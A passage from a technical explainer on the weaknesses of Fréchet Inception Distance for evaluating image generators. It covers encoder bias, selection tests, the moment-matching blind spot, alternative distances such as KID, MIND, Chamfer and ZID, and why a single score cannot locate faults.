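| Cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 |
| Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that a 60 percent improvement would normally count as a major breakthrough and should be obvious to anyone looking at the images, but they saw no clear improvement. They also compared the tenth of the candidates with the largest weights to the tenth with the smallest. Both groups contained realistic faces and visible defects in roughly equal proportions, so the weights had not simply removed the bad images.

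As a further check, they measured the selected sets with other encoders. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier. SwAV learned its features without class labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. The table shows how far the Fréchet distance fell on each encoder's features when the weights came from Inception:

| Images | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
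| Faces (FFHQ) | 66.4% | 37.0% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Cats | 63.0% | 41.8% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Cars | 62.7% | 33.1% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| Places | 72.3% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Dogs | 42.2% | 17.1% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The gain carried over best to the other ImageNet classifier, which suggests that much of it is related to ImageNet labels. Selecting the faces by their logits gave an FID of 2.22, nearly as low as the 1.78 from selecting them by their features. This is better evidence that features and logits contain much the same information, at least for FID.

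A different distance on the same features would not have exposed the trick. The Kernel Inception Distance fell by 87.5 percent on FFHQ, and a version of it sensitive to every moment of the distribution fell by 88.1 percent. The weakness therefore comes from the features, not from summarising them by a mean and a covariance.

### How many classes it takes

The top class alone accounts for a reduction of about 10 percent, far less than the 66 percent achieved by selection on all the features. To find out what accounts for the difference, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues gave each image a list with a one for each of its *N* most probable classes and a zero for every other class. The list omits the probabilities themselves. They then optimised the selection weights as before, but to match the mean and covariance of these lists instead of those of the features.

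The mean of the lists gives the share of images in which each class is among the top *N*. The covariance reflects how often two classes appear together. If "suit" and "bow tie" usually occur in the same real portraits, a generated set that has the right number of each but puts them in different portraits would not match the real covariance.

FID, still computed on the usual Inception features, fell steeply over the first few values of *N* and levelled off slightly above 1.78. The effect was much smaller when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used *N* classes from the middle of each image's ranking instead of the top. The Fréchet distance on CLIP features hardly changed throughout. FID on these portraits thus depends heavily on which few objects the classifier finds in each picture and in what combinations.

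### Did the selected images improve?

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of the reduction in FID was in the perceptual null space, though they allow that the images may have improved slightly. They base this on the small change in the score when CLIP features are used and on their own inspection of the images, without a panel of raters.

The CLIP result is hard to interpret because percentages from different encoders have no common scale. A 4 percent fall could be substantial if the CLIP distance responds weakly to everything. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues anticipate this objection by pointing to another pair of generators, discussed below, whose CLIP distances differed by about 40 percent and whose images differed visibly in quality. This comparison shows that the CLIP distance can detect a large improvement, but not whether it would miss a smaller one.

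The measure being optimised can also be expected to improve more than any other. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, researchers trained copies of one generator to minimise the Fréchet distance on different encoders, and each copy scored best on the encoder it had trained on. Training on Inception features cut FID from 3.31 to 0.81, or 76 percent, but cut the CLIP distance by only about 10 percent. The selection tests showed much the same pattern, but here the researchers judged that the images looked better than before. A small drop in CLIP distance therefore doesn't prove that the images haven't improved.

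FID is supposed to compare sets of images, and a set of portraits with the right share of bow ties does resemble the real set more closely than one with too few. Someone who needs generated data with realistic proportions might value that. The selection tests undermine FID as a measure of visual quality, because they show that it can fall by two thirds without the pictures looking any better, but the selected set may still be closer to the real one in other respects.

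### Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2

A generator could gain by accident the same FID advantage that comes from deliberately selecting images from 250,000 candidates, although nobody builds generators that way. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) trained GANs in which the discriminator, the half that classifies images as real or generated, used features from an existing network, usually one trained on ImageNet. This made training much faster and gave record FIDs on 22 image datasets. On FFHQ, their model reached an FID of 3.39, compared with 7.32 for StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2, under the same limit of 10 million training images. The best published StyleGAN2 reached 3.62 after longer training.

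Sauer and colleagues themselves reported that some of the faces had wrong proportions and other defects despite the low FID. They also asked 28 people to compare sheets of nine images. Their answers largely agreed with FID across the collections, but on FFHQ they reflected the same defects.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared this model, which they call Projected FastGAN, with a StyleGAN2 that had a similar FID and covered a similar share of the variety in FFHQ. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its CLIP distance was much worse. The researchers believe that information about ImageNet classes leaked from the discriminator into the generator, which learned to reproduce fringe classes more faithfully than faces.

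The comparison shows that two models with equal FIDs can clearly differ in quality. The leak is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate it, and some of Sauer and colleagues' results complicate it. On church photographs, they got an FID of 4.40 with a discriminator built on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, and 3.80 with one built on a ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method. Low FIDs therefore don't require a discriminator trained on ImageNet, although the best result, 1.65, came from one.

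CLIP distance was not dependable either. When Sauer and colleagues computed it for their FFHQ models, Projected GAN scored better (7.55) than StyleGAN2-ADA (10.3), which matches the FID ranking despite the defects that people saw in Projected GAN's images. Sauer and colleagues used a different CLIP network and a weaker StyleGAN2 than Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did, and either difference might explain why the two results disagree. Sauer and colleagues also regard diversity as their model's main strength, and diversity is hard to judge from nine images.

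A pretrained discriminator can also improve images in ways that people notice. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) used a related method with several pretrained networks and only 1,000 training images per collection. The method lowered FID, and raters preferred its images to StyleGAN2-ADA's in 63.5 percent of comparisons for cats, 60.5 percent for churches and 53.8 percent for faces. The preference was weakest for faces, the subject that ImageNet's labels cover least.

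### What FID remains good for

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues don't recommend abandoning FID. They say a large value is a fairly reliable sign of failed training, and that FID is highly dependable for monitoring whether a training run is still improving. They also say that improvements in FID from adjusting a model's settings generally correspond to better images. They base these claims on practical experience, including that of people who have trained more than 10,000 generative models, and not on a controlled experiment.

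FID comparisons can be unreliable between models with different architectures or training methods, because one model may happen to reproduce fringe classes better. In such cases, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues advise checking any improvement in FID against a Fréchet distance computed with an encoder that was not trained on ImageNet. They are especially wary of generators that use ImageNet classifiers during training, and suspect that using such classifiers to filter training data or guide sampling could cause similar problems.

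### Later evidence

These 2022 experiments used GANs, mostly on subjects such as faces and cats. Later researchers have found similar weaknesses in other settings, including some where the score improves while the output gets visibly worse.

*On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) applies the selection test to video. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) uses the same formula as FID, with features from a network trained to classify human actions. Ge and colleagues first selected 2,048 clips from 16,384 candidates and found that the clips with the smallest weights looked worse, so the selection brought a real improvement. They then froze every clip by repeating its first frame 16 times, so that selection could not improve the motion. Selection still cut FVD by 32 to 55 percent. For one model trained on time-lapse films of the sky, the selected frozen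 clips scored 115.55, better than the 157.13 of its ordinary moving clips. With an encoder that had learned largely without labels, the reductions were only 5 to 13 percent.

For still images, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked FID more directly in *AdvFD*. They took a trained ImageNet generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to its images, solely to lower FID. The noise was clearly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. This goes further than the 2022 perceptual null space result, where the images looked about the same before and after. It also shows that the problem isn't limited to subjects missing from ImageNet, since the generator's images were of ImageNet's own categories.

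Gao and colleagues saw the same effect while training another generator to minimise the Fréchet distance on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, that distance fell by 29.4 percent, while the distance on CLIP features rose by 8.5 percent. A rise under a second encoder is a stronger warning than the small falls in the selection tests, because low sensitivity can't explain it.

Some researchers now follow Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' recommendation to check FID against a Fréchet distance computed on another network's features. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) uses DINOv2, a network trained without labels. *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026) uses CLIP because Inception's training on ImageNet "could introduce bias", and finds largely the same results with both metrics. Such agreement makes it less likely that an improvement is peculiar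 to Inception. However, every encoder misses some of what is in an image. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues found that what a network captures depends strongly on how it was trained. A later section compares heatmaps for several encoders.

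## What do a mean and a covariance leave out?

A better encoder would change which features FID compares, but FID would still reduce each set's feature vectors to a mean and a covariance. Two different distributions can have the same mean and covariance, in which case the FID between them is zero.

### Every distribution has a double

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that every feature distribution has a double of this kind, unless its covariance is zero. (This paper is separate from the work of Chen and colleagues on sample-size bias.) If the distribution is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one such double.

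If P is Gaussian, we can use coin flips to construct a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. For example, suppose a single feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. If heads gives 8 and tails gives 2, the mean and standard deviation stay the same, but only two values ever occur. With many features, we start at the mean and flip a separate coin for each eigenvector of the covariance matrix, moving one standard deviation up or down in that direction. If the covariance is zero, no other distribution matches, because every image has the same features and the mean describes them completely.

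Inception features can't follow a Gaussian distribution exactly. Each feature is an average of activations that are never negative, but a Gaussian with any spread produces some negative values. The Gaussian that FID fits to the features of a set of photographs therefore differs from their actual distribution, yet the Fréchet distance between the two is zero because they have the same mean and covariance.

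Vashist and colleagues give an example with two distributions. In one, the features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. In the other, they are independent and uniform between −√3 and √3. A uniform distribution between −*a* and *a* has variance *a*²/3, which is 1 when *a* is √3. Both distributions therefore have a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero.

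The average cubes agree too, since both distributions are symmetric, but the average fourth power is 3 for the Gaussian and 1.8 for the uniform distribution. About 8 percent of the Gaussian values lie outside the range from −√3 to √3, which contains all the uniform values. With 2,048 features, a typical Gaussian vector has about 170 values outside this range, so checking each vector for even one of them would tell the two sets apart almost without error.

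For one feature, matching the values in order from lowest to highest gives a correlation of √(3/π), or about 0.9772, and an average squared difference of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9772 = 0.0456. Over 2,048 independent features this adds up to about 93, which is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the distributions themselves. FID misses this difference because the distance between the Gaussians fitted to them is 0.

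This error can make the Fréchet distance smaller than the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance, but never larger. When one distribution is moved onto another, the average squared distance moved depends on their means, their covariances and the correlations between starting points and destinations. Gaussians can reach the correlations that minimise this average for given covariances, but other distributions may not. After removing the sample-size bias, an evaluator can conclude from a large FID that the features differ, but cannot conclude from a small one that they are similar.

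### Noise that scores better than photographs

The proof constructs feature vectors that may not correspond to any images, so Chen looked for actual images. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 pixels across, and adjusted the pixels step by step until the mean and covariance of their Inception features came close to those of an ImageNet reference sample. The resulting images still looked like noise but had an FID of 24.7, while 512 real ImageNet photographs outside the reference sample had an FID of 58.6.

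The photographs score so badly because the sample-size bias is severe when each of the two samples has only 512 images. Each sample varies in at most 511 of the 2,048 directions of feature space, and these directions differ slightly between the samples, so each has variance that the other lacks.

Chen also points out that the noise images had an advantage. They were scored against the same reference sample they had been adjusted to match, so they could reproduce its chance peculiarities, which new photographs could not. Another experiment suggests how large this advantage is. Chen fitted a Gaussian to 2,500 reference vectors, drew new vectors from it, and compared their Fréchet distance with that of held-out real images. In all four combinations of dataset and encoder, the Gaussian vectors scored between 44 and 47 percent of the real-real baseline. A ratio of about half would be expected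 if the held-out images' distance reflects two sampling errors, their own and the reference sample's, and the Gaussian vectors' distance reflects only their own. The noise images scored 42 percent of their baseline, so much of their lead may come from the same advantage.

The experiment shows that a set of unrecognisable images can match the reference mean and covariance more closely than real photographs do. It does not show that the noise would beat photographs on a new reference sample, or that the method would work with 50,000 images, and it is not evidence that ordinary training leads a generator towards such images. The result also depends on a weakness of the encoder, because the match is possible only if Inception gives noise much the same average features as photographs.

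A second test avoids most of these difficulties by working on features directly. Chen constructed a distribution with two peaks and the same mean and covariance as the features of real CIFAR-10 photographs, then drew fresh samples from it. These samples could not copy the accidents of a particular reference sample. The table lists this test with the others:

| Set compared with the reference | Images or vectors per set | Its FID | FID of held-out real images |
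|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images adjusted to an ImageNet sample | 512 | 24.7 | 58.6 |
| Noise images adjusted to a CIFAR-10 sample | 512 | 31.1 | 76.0 |
| Two-peaked features, forced to match the sample exactly | 2,500 | 0.003 | 19.5 |
| Two-peaked features, fresh draws | 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Two-peaked features, fresh draws | 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

In the last two rows, FID falls as the samples grow, but it falls equally for the real and the two-peaked features. Adding images removes the bias, but FID still doesn't distinguish the two distributions. This is the clearest evidence for the blind spot, though it comes from artificial feature vectors, not a generator's output.

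Berthet and colleagues found that matched moments can also hide a complete lack of variety. They proved that 4,096 points are enough to reproduce any mean and covariance of 2,048 features. The points lie in pairs on either side of the mean, one pair along each eigenvector of the covariance, and all at the same distance from the mean. Points along directions with more variance get more weight. They then took 4,096 copies of a single image and imperceptibly changed the pixels of each copy to move its features towards one of the points. FID fell to 11.2 percent of its original value, although the copies still looked identical.

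### Kernel distances

One way to compare more than two moments is to measure how similar the images are in pairs. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a kernel *k*, a function that assigns a similarity to two feature vectors. Writing *x* and *x*′ for two generated images and *y* and *y*′ for two real ones, it is

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

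If the two sets come from the same distribution, a generated image resembles a real one as much as it resembles another generated one, and the terms cancel. If the sets differ in a way the kernel captures, images resemble others in their own set more than images in the other set, and the result is positive.

Bińkowski and colleagues introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) in 2018. It is the MMD on Inception features with the kernel (*x*·*y*/2048 + 1)³, where *x*·*y* is the sum of the products of corresponding features. KID is attractive in practice because it has an unbiased estimator, which leaves out each image's similarity to itself. The estimate is right on average at any sample size, but it can be slightly negative when the sets are alike.

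Multiplying out the cube gives products of up to three features, so KID compares the first three moments, one more than FID. It still misses differences that appear only in higher moments. In the Gaussian and uniform example, the first three moments agree, so the true KID is also zero. Chen also computed a KID of −0.00005 for the ImageNet noise images, against 0.00001 for the held-out photographs, so KID did not detect the noise either.

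With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/σ), the MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, because it is zero only if they are identical. But someone has to choose the width σ. If σ is very large, nearly all pairs count as similar and the result depends mostly on the means. If it is very small, nearly all pairs count as unrelated, and finding a difference takes very many images. Berthet and colleagues also object to the amount of computation, because the number of similarities grows with the square of the number of images. Two sets of 50,000 images require 2.5 billion similarities between the sets alone.

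### Sorting along random directions

Berthet and colleagues use a measure called MIND, which compares distributions by their sorted values along random directions. It is based on the sliced Wasserstein distance and needs no kernel width. The sliced Wasserstein distance is zero only if the distributions are equal, because a distribution's projections onto all possible directions determine it completely.

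Sorting takes little compute, and between 100 and 1,000 directions are enough. With the recommended 5,000 images, MIND takes less than a hundredth of the time and less than a tenth of the memory that FID takes, not counting the generation and encoding of the images. MIND also resisted the attack with 4,096 copies of one image better, but changes that nobody could see still reduced it to 31.1 percent of its original value, compared with 11.2 percent for FID and 12.2 percent for a Gaussian-kernel MMD.

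In high dimensions, comparing two distributions along random directions can miss a large difference between them, as the Gaussian and uniform example shows. A random direction mixes all 2,048 features, and a weighted sum of that many independent uniform values is very nearly Gaussian, so the sorted values almost agree in nearly every direction. The true MIND in this example is about 0.0002, much too small to detect with 5,000 images, although the full squared 2-Wasserstein distance is about 93. Real features are correlated, so the effect should be weaker for them.

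Chen's results suggest that it still matters. Chen altered real CIFAR-10 features in eight ways and checked how often each measure scored the severe version of a change higher than the mild one. MIND's ordering was correct 84 percent of the time on average, but only 51 percent for the kind of change it handled worst, which is no better than guessing.

*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) uses the sliced Wasserstein distance on features from CLIP or DINOv2 instead of Inception. It proves that the number of projection directions needed for a given accuracy depends on how many dimensions the features effectively occupy, not on how many features there are. With 512 directions and up to 10,000 images, the distance takes 3 to 70 milliseconds to compute, whereas FID takes 11 to 19 seconds. Encoding the images takes much longer than computing either version of APEX, so the faster distance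 saves little time unless it also lets the evaluator use fewer images.

To compare sensitivity, Gallegati and colleagues took 1,000 images from each of six collections, ranging from faces to chest X-rays, and damaged them with blur, compression, colour shifts and other distortions. They counted the damage as detected if the distance exceeded 95 percent of the distances between undamaged subsets.

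| Encoder | Distance | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Sliced Wasserstein (APEX) | 96.7% |
| CLIP | Gaussian-kernel MMD (CMMD) | 96.7% |
| DINOv2 | Sliced Wasserstein (APEX) | 93.3% |
| DINOv2 | Gaussian-kernel MMD | 93.3% |
| Inception-v3 | KID | 89.4% |
| Inception-v3 | FID | 87.2% |

With the same encoder, the sliced and kernel distances had the same detection rate, so the gain over FID in this test seems to come mostly from the encoder. But on CLIP features, the sliced distance's relative variation from one sample to another was two to five times smaller than that of CMMD, which a later section discusses.

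### Distances to the nearest neighbour

Vashist and colleagues use a Chamfer distance to measure fidelity and diversity separately. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance in feature space from each generated image to the closest real image. Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the closest generated image. Lower is better for both.

Vashist and colleagues give an example of two different sets of points on a plane with the same mean and sample covariance. The real set is the five corners of a regular pentagon, all one unit from the centre. The generated set has one point at the centre and five at the corners of a slightly larger regular pentagon, rotated so that its corners fall between those of the real one. The Fréchet distance between the sets is zero, but Chamfer-Fidelity is about 0.72 and Chamfer-Coverage is about 0.66.

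Each score is an average over images, so an evaluator can list the generated images farthest from any real one, or the real images that the generator has failed to cover. An evaluator can't do this with FID. The scores are also faster to compute, taking 4.2 seconds on one graphics processor with 100,000 images in each set, compared with 26 seconds for FID.

The Chamfer measures respond weakly to wrong proportions. Vashist and colleagues drew sets of real ImageNet photographs and increased the share that came from 100 of the 1,000 classes from 10 to 90 percent. FID climbed from 0.76 to 26.64, while Chamfer-Coverage rose only from 10.09 to 11.14 and Chamfer-Fidelity barely moved. Chamfer-Coverage was 12.99 when the other 900 classes were missing altogether. A few images of a rare class are enough to give every real image of that class a fairly close neighbour. FID is therefore more informative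 about whether a generator produces hens as often as it should.

Chamfer-Fidelity, where lower is better, can also give generated images better scores than real ones. On Inception features, 10,000 images from the one-step generator iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50 against 10,000 real photographs, while another 10,000 real photographs scored 10.59. This is presumably because generators tend to produce typical images, which have close neighbours, while real collections include more unusual ones. A generator that copied the reference photographs would score zero, the best possible result.

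Trained generators with similar FIDs sometimes have very different Chamfer scores. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, has an FID of 2.09 and a Chamfer-Fidelity score of 76.17, while DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, has 1.92 and 58.00. However, Vashist and colleagues computed the Chamfer scores on DINOv2 features, so the two metrics differ in encoder as well as distance. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features also differs clearly between the models, at 318 for StyleGAN-XL and 109 for DiT-XL/2.

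Two generators, built from different starting networks, were trained to minimise the Fréchet distance itself on Inception features, and both reached an FID of 0.39. One of them, pMF-H, improved on both Chamfer scores compared with its original version. The other, JiT-H, got worse on both, even though its FID fell from 1.65 to 0.39. Its fidelity score went from 56.58 to 61.71 and its coverage score from 52.65 to 54.45. The retrained JiT-H also produces an image in one step, while the original used 99 evaluations of the network, which may be part of why its Chamfer scores got worse.

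### Too little spread or too much

Chen's own measure, ZID, starts from similarities between pairs of images, as MMD does, but keeps information that MMD discards. Let *A* be the total similarity among pairs of real images, and *B* the total among pairs of generated ones. If the two sets come from the same source, shuffling the labels "real" and "generated" across all the images should make little difference to either total.

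MMD depends only on a weighted sum of *A* and *B*, which rises when the two sets occupy different regions of feature space. ZID also uses the difference *A* − *B*. If the generated images vary too little, they resemble one another closely, so *B* is higher than its average over shuffled labels, while *A* may be lower than its own. These two deviations largely cancel in the sum but reinforce each other in the difference. A negative difference indicates too little spread in the generated set, and a positive one indicates too much.

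Chen calculates the sum and the difference for three kinds of similarity. One uses the ranking of each image's nearest neighbours, and the other two use a wide and a narrow Gaussian kernel. This gives six numbers, each expressed in standard deviations from its average under shuffled labels. The ZID score combines them so that one extreme number is enough to make it high and numbers with opposite signs cannot cancel.

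The score comes with a permutation test. Chen shuffles the labels, usually 499 times, and recomputes the score each time. If the true labels give a higher score than every shuffled version, the *p*-value is 1 in 500, or 0.002. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and unlike FID alone, it indicates whether a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

ZID detected the sets that FID missed. The noise images scored 17.2 and the held-out photographs scored 0.86. With 2,000 vectors per set, the two-peaked features had a median score of 84.3, compared with 0.32 for real features. For the noise images, the wide and narrow kernels gave opposite signs, so Chen reports no direction of spread.

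ZID's sign is most useful when a generator can fail in two ways. Chen scored 500 images per class from DiT-XL/2 at different guidance scales. Raising the scale makes images more typical but less varied. For one class, FID was nearly the same without guidance (121.0) as at a scale of 8 (121.3), but ZID went from +44.7 to −128.3. The images without guidance were too scattered, and the strongly guided ones were too similar.

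Chen also measured how often several methods could detect a given change in CIFAR-10 features, using 200 images per set and a threshold at which each method would raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time:

| Change to the features | ZID | FID | KID | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5 percent | 97% | 8% | 6% | 18% |
| Random noise added | 68% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Mean shifted | 91% | 67% | 97% | 93% |
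| Two of the ten classes missing | 85% | 93% | 88% | 83% |

FID did best when classes were missing, which is one of the failures that matter most in practice. It did badly on small changes in spread because it squares the difference between standard deviations. Reducing the standard deviations by 5 percent adds only 0.05², or 0.25 percent, of the total variance to the true distance, and with 200 images the sampling error is much larger than that. FID improves with more data. In a related test on Gaussian vectors with 100 features, it detected the same reduction 75 percent of the time with 1,000 vectors per set, while KID remained at 8 percent.

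ZID also has limitations. It requires kernel similarities between all pairs of images, and Chen's generator tests used at most 5,000 images per set. Scores are comparable only at the same sample size, because the same discrepancy produces a more extreme score with more data. The yes-or-no test has limited use for ranking, because it rejected equality for every setting of DiT-XL/2 and for the GAN and the older diffusion model that Chen compared with real photographs. Evaluators already know that current generators are imperfect, so they would have to rely on the score and the sign.

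### What a better distance cannot supply

None of these measures corrects the encoder's flaws. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected generated faces to lower FID on FFHQ, KID also fell, by 87.5 percent. On their other four collections, KID fell by 87 to 96 percent. The version of KID that responds to every moment fell by nearly the same amounts, and changing its kernel width made no qualitative difference.

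Those selections matched only the mean and covariance, yet a measure of all the moments improved almost as much as if they had targeted it. So for ordinary StyleGAN2 images, most of the difference measured by these kernel distances was already present in the first two moments. FID does miss the differences in Chen's constructed examples, but this probably distorts everyday comparisons less than the choice of features does. It should matter more for generators trained to minimise FID, because that objective does not constrain the higher moments.

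A better distance also fails to show which features differ. MMD and MIND each give one number for the whole feature space. Evaluators can use the Chamfer distance to find a generated hen that lies far from every real image, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the hen's feet, its plumage or the lawn behind it. ZID can indicate that a set of hens varies too little, but not whether the missing variety is in their poses, colours or surroundings. If a distance that captures every moment were exactly zero, every feature would have to match. Evaluators can never be certain of that from a finite sample, and a small score could come from slight errors in many features or a serious error in one.

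## Why does a small distance not show which features match?

Even if the encoder were perfect and its features were exactly Gaussian, the Fréchet distance would combine all the differences between the two means and the two covariances into one number, so very different faults could produce the same score.

### Three generators with the same score

Suppose that an encoder supplies only two features, one for grass and one for dogs. On the real photographs each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Three generators each get one thing wrong:

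| Generator | Fault | Calculation | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The mean for grass is 1 | (1 − 0)² | 1 |
| B | The standard deviation for grass is 2 | (2 − 1)² | 1 |
| C | Grass and dogs have a correlation of 0.992 | 2 + 2 − 2(√1.992 + √0.008) | 1 |

Generator A puts too much grass in its pictures. Generator B has the right amount on average, but too many of its pictures are all lawn or have no lawn at all. Generator C gets both grass and dogs right when each is checked separately, but its dogs are almost always on lawns and its lawns almost always have dogs. The three need different repairs, and the score is the same for all of them. (The correlation has to be extreme to cost this much. At 0.5, the distance would be only 0.14.)

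Many other faults give a distance of 1. One generator could shift the mean for grass by 0.6 and the mean for dogs by 0.8, which gives 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Another could put exactly the average amount of grass in every picture, which gives (0 − 1)² = 1. The distance is therefore the same whether grass varies twice as much as it should or not at all. Chen also points out that FID stays the same when the real and generated sets are swapped, so it can't show which set is more varied.

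Knowing the FID gives one equation relating all 2.1 million means and covariances, and that equation determines every one of them only if the FID is exactly zero.

### What a small FID guarantees

A small FID does limit the size of any single fault. Take any feature direction, meaning any weighted combination of the features whose squared weights add up to 1, and compute its value for every image. If the values have mean *a* and standard deviation *s* on the real images, and mean *b* and standard deviation *t* on the generated ones, then

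(*a* − *b*)² + (*s* − *t*)² ≤ FID.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* derives the inequality by moving one Gaussian onto the other with the smallest possible average squared distance, which is the FID. This movement also carries the real values along the chosen direction onto the generated ones, and the average squared distance moved along that direction cannot exceed the FID. The left side of the inequality is the smallest average squared distance needed to match the values along that direction alone, so it cannot exceed the FID either.

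With an FID of 1.5, for example, the two means differ by at most about 1.22 (√1.5) along any direction, and so do the two standard deviations. This limit holds for every feature and every combination of features at once. It applies to the true distance, without sampling error, and it restricts only the mean and spread along a direction, not the shape of the distribution.

Generators A and B reach the limit along the grass feature. For generator C, the grass and dog features each give a difference of zero. C differs from the real images along the direction "grass minus dogs", where the standard deviation is 1 for real images but only 0.09 for generated ones, because grass and dogs nearly always rise and fall together in C's images. The squared difference between these standard deviations is 0.83, and no other direction gives a larger value.

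### Features that are cheap to lose

The guarantee is weak because FID measures differences in the features' raw units, without dividing by how much each feature normally varies. A limit of 1.22 is strict for a feature with a standard deviation of 10, but a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 could stop varying and add only 0.01 to the FID. Losing the variation in a hundred such features, if they are independent, would add only 1.

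Rare features are cheap for the same reason. Suppose that a feature has the value 1 in 1 percent of real images and 0 in the rest, independently of the other features. Its mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If it never appears in the generated images, both fall to zero, and FID rises by

0.01² + 0.0099 = 0.01.

In a set of 50,000 real images, 500 would have this feature, so a person looking for it would soon notice that the generator never produces it. But its absence adds only 0.01 to FID. That is a third of the gap between W-Flow and FACM, the two best models in the ranking quoted earlier, and much smaller than the sample-size bias of about 0.63 in a standard FID with 50,000 images. Shifting the mean of a common feature by 0.1 would raise FID by the same amount. If the generator produced the rare feature half as often as it should, FID would rise by less than 0.001.

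*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence of this effect in BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, by examining one category at a time. For "lemon" and "broccoli", the generator missed much of the real variety, according to a measure described below, but its FID was still quite good. The paper explains that pictures of lemons vary little to begin with, so losing much of that variation raises FID only slightly.

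One could rescale every feature to have the same spread before computing the distance. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, recommend this for tables of data, where switching a column from metres to centimetres should not change how good the generated data look. Rescaling isn't clearly an improvement for Inception features, because some may vary little only because they carry little information about the image, and rescaling would make them count as much as the rest. The result would also depend on which directions one chose to rescale, whereas the ordinary FID does not depend on any such choice.

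### No preferred features

The feature vectors of the real and generated images form two clouds of points. Rotating both clouds together doesn't change the distances between points, so the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other also stays the same. In the formula, a rotation *R* turns each mean μ into *R*μ and each covariance Σ into *R*Σ*R*ᵀ, and neither term changes. FID would therefore be the same if it were computed from 2,048 perpendicular mixtures of Inception's features instead of the features themselves.

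Rotating the two-feature example by 45 degrees replaces "grass" and "dogs" with two mixtures, (grass + dogs)/√2 and (grass − dogs)/√2. On the real photographs, the mixtures also have means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and no correlation. The generators' faults now look different:

| Generator | Fault in terms of grass and dogs | Fault in terms of the two mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| A | One mean is off by 1 | Both means are off by 0.71 |
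| B | One standard deviation is 2 | Both standard deviations are 1.58, with a correlation of 0.6 |
| C | The correlation is 0.992 | The standard deviations are 1.41 and 0.09, with no correlation |

Generator C's wrong correlation now appears as two wrong spreads, and part of generator B's wrong spread now appears as a correlation. Both descriptions are correct, and each generator still scores 1. Nobody can therefore say which feature is at fault until they decide which directions count as features. The means and covariances are enough to trace the distance to any chosen direction, as the next section explains, but they don't determine which directions to choose.

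### Units and concepts

The obvious features to compare are the 2,048 that Inception computes, which interpretability researchers call units or neurons. The network treats these differently from other directions in the feature space because it sets negative activations to zero separately for each unit. If each unit responded to one recognisable thing, an evaluator could list the units that differ most between real and generated images and see what the generator had got wrong.

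But a single unit, or neuron, often responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) credits this observation to Olah and colleagues, who in 2020 tried to explain InceptionV1, an older relative of Inception-v3, by working out what its neurons detect and how they combine into "circuits". Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, describes polysemantic neurons as the main obstacle to this early work.

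A polysemantic unit, which responds to unrelated things, can hide a generator's errors. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cellphones and rulers, which can activate the same neuron. Suppose that a unit has the value 1 for either object and 0 otherwise, that each object appears in 10 percent of the real images, and that the two never appear in the same image, real or generated. A generator that draws cellphones in 5 percent of its images and rulers in 15 percent would match the unit's mean and variance exactly.

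The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have units. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe how a network could do this by giving each concept its own direction, not quite perpendicular to the others. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 exactly perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more nearly perpendicular ones. Two directions picked at random are typically only about one degree from perpendicular.

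If concepts are directions, most of them are spread over many units. Suppose a concept raises 100 units by 0.1 each. If every generated image contains the concept and no real image does, this adds 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the FID. But each unit accounts for only 0.01 of this, so the concept would be easy to overlook in a list of units.

Researchers now look for these directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a feature vector *x* as a longer list *h*, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs *x* from the list. In its simplest form, training minimises

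‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁,

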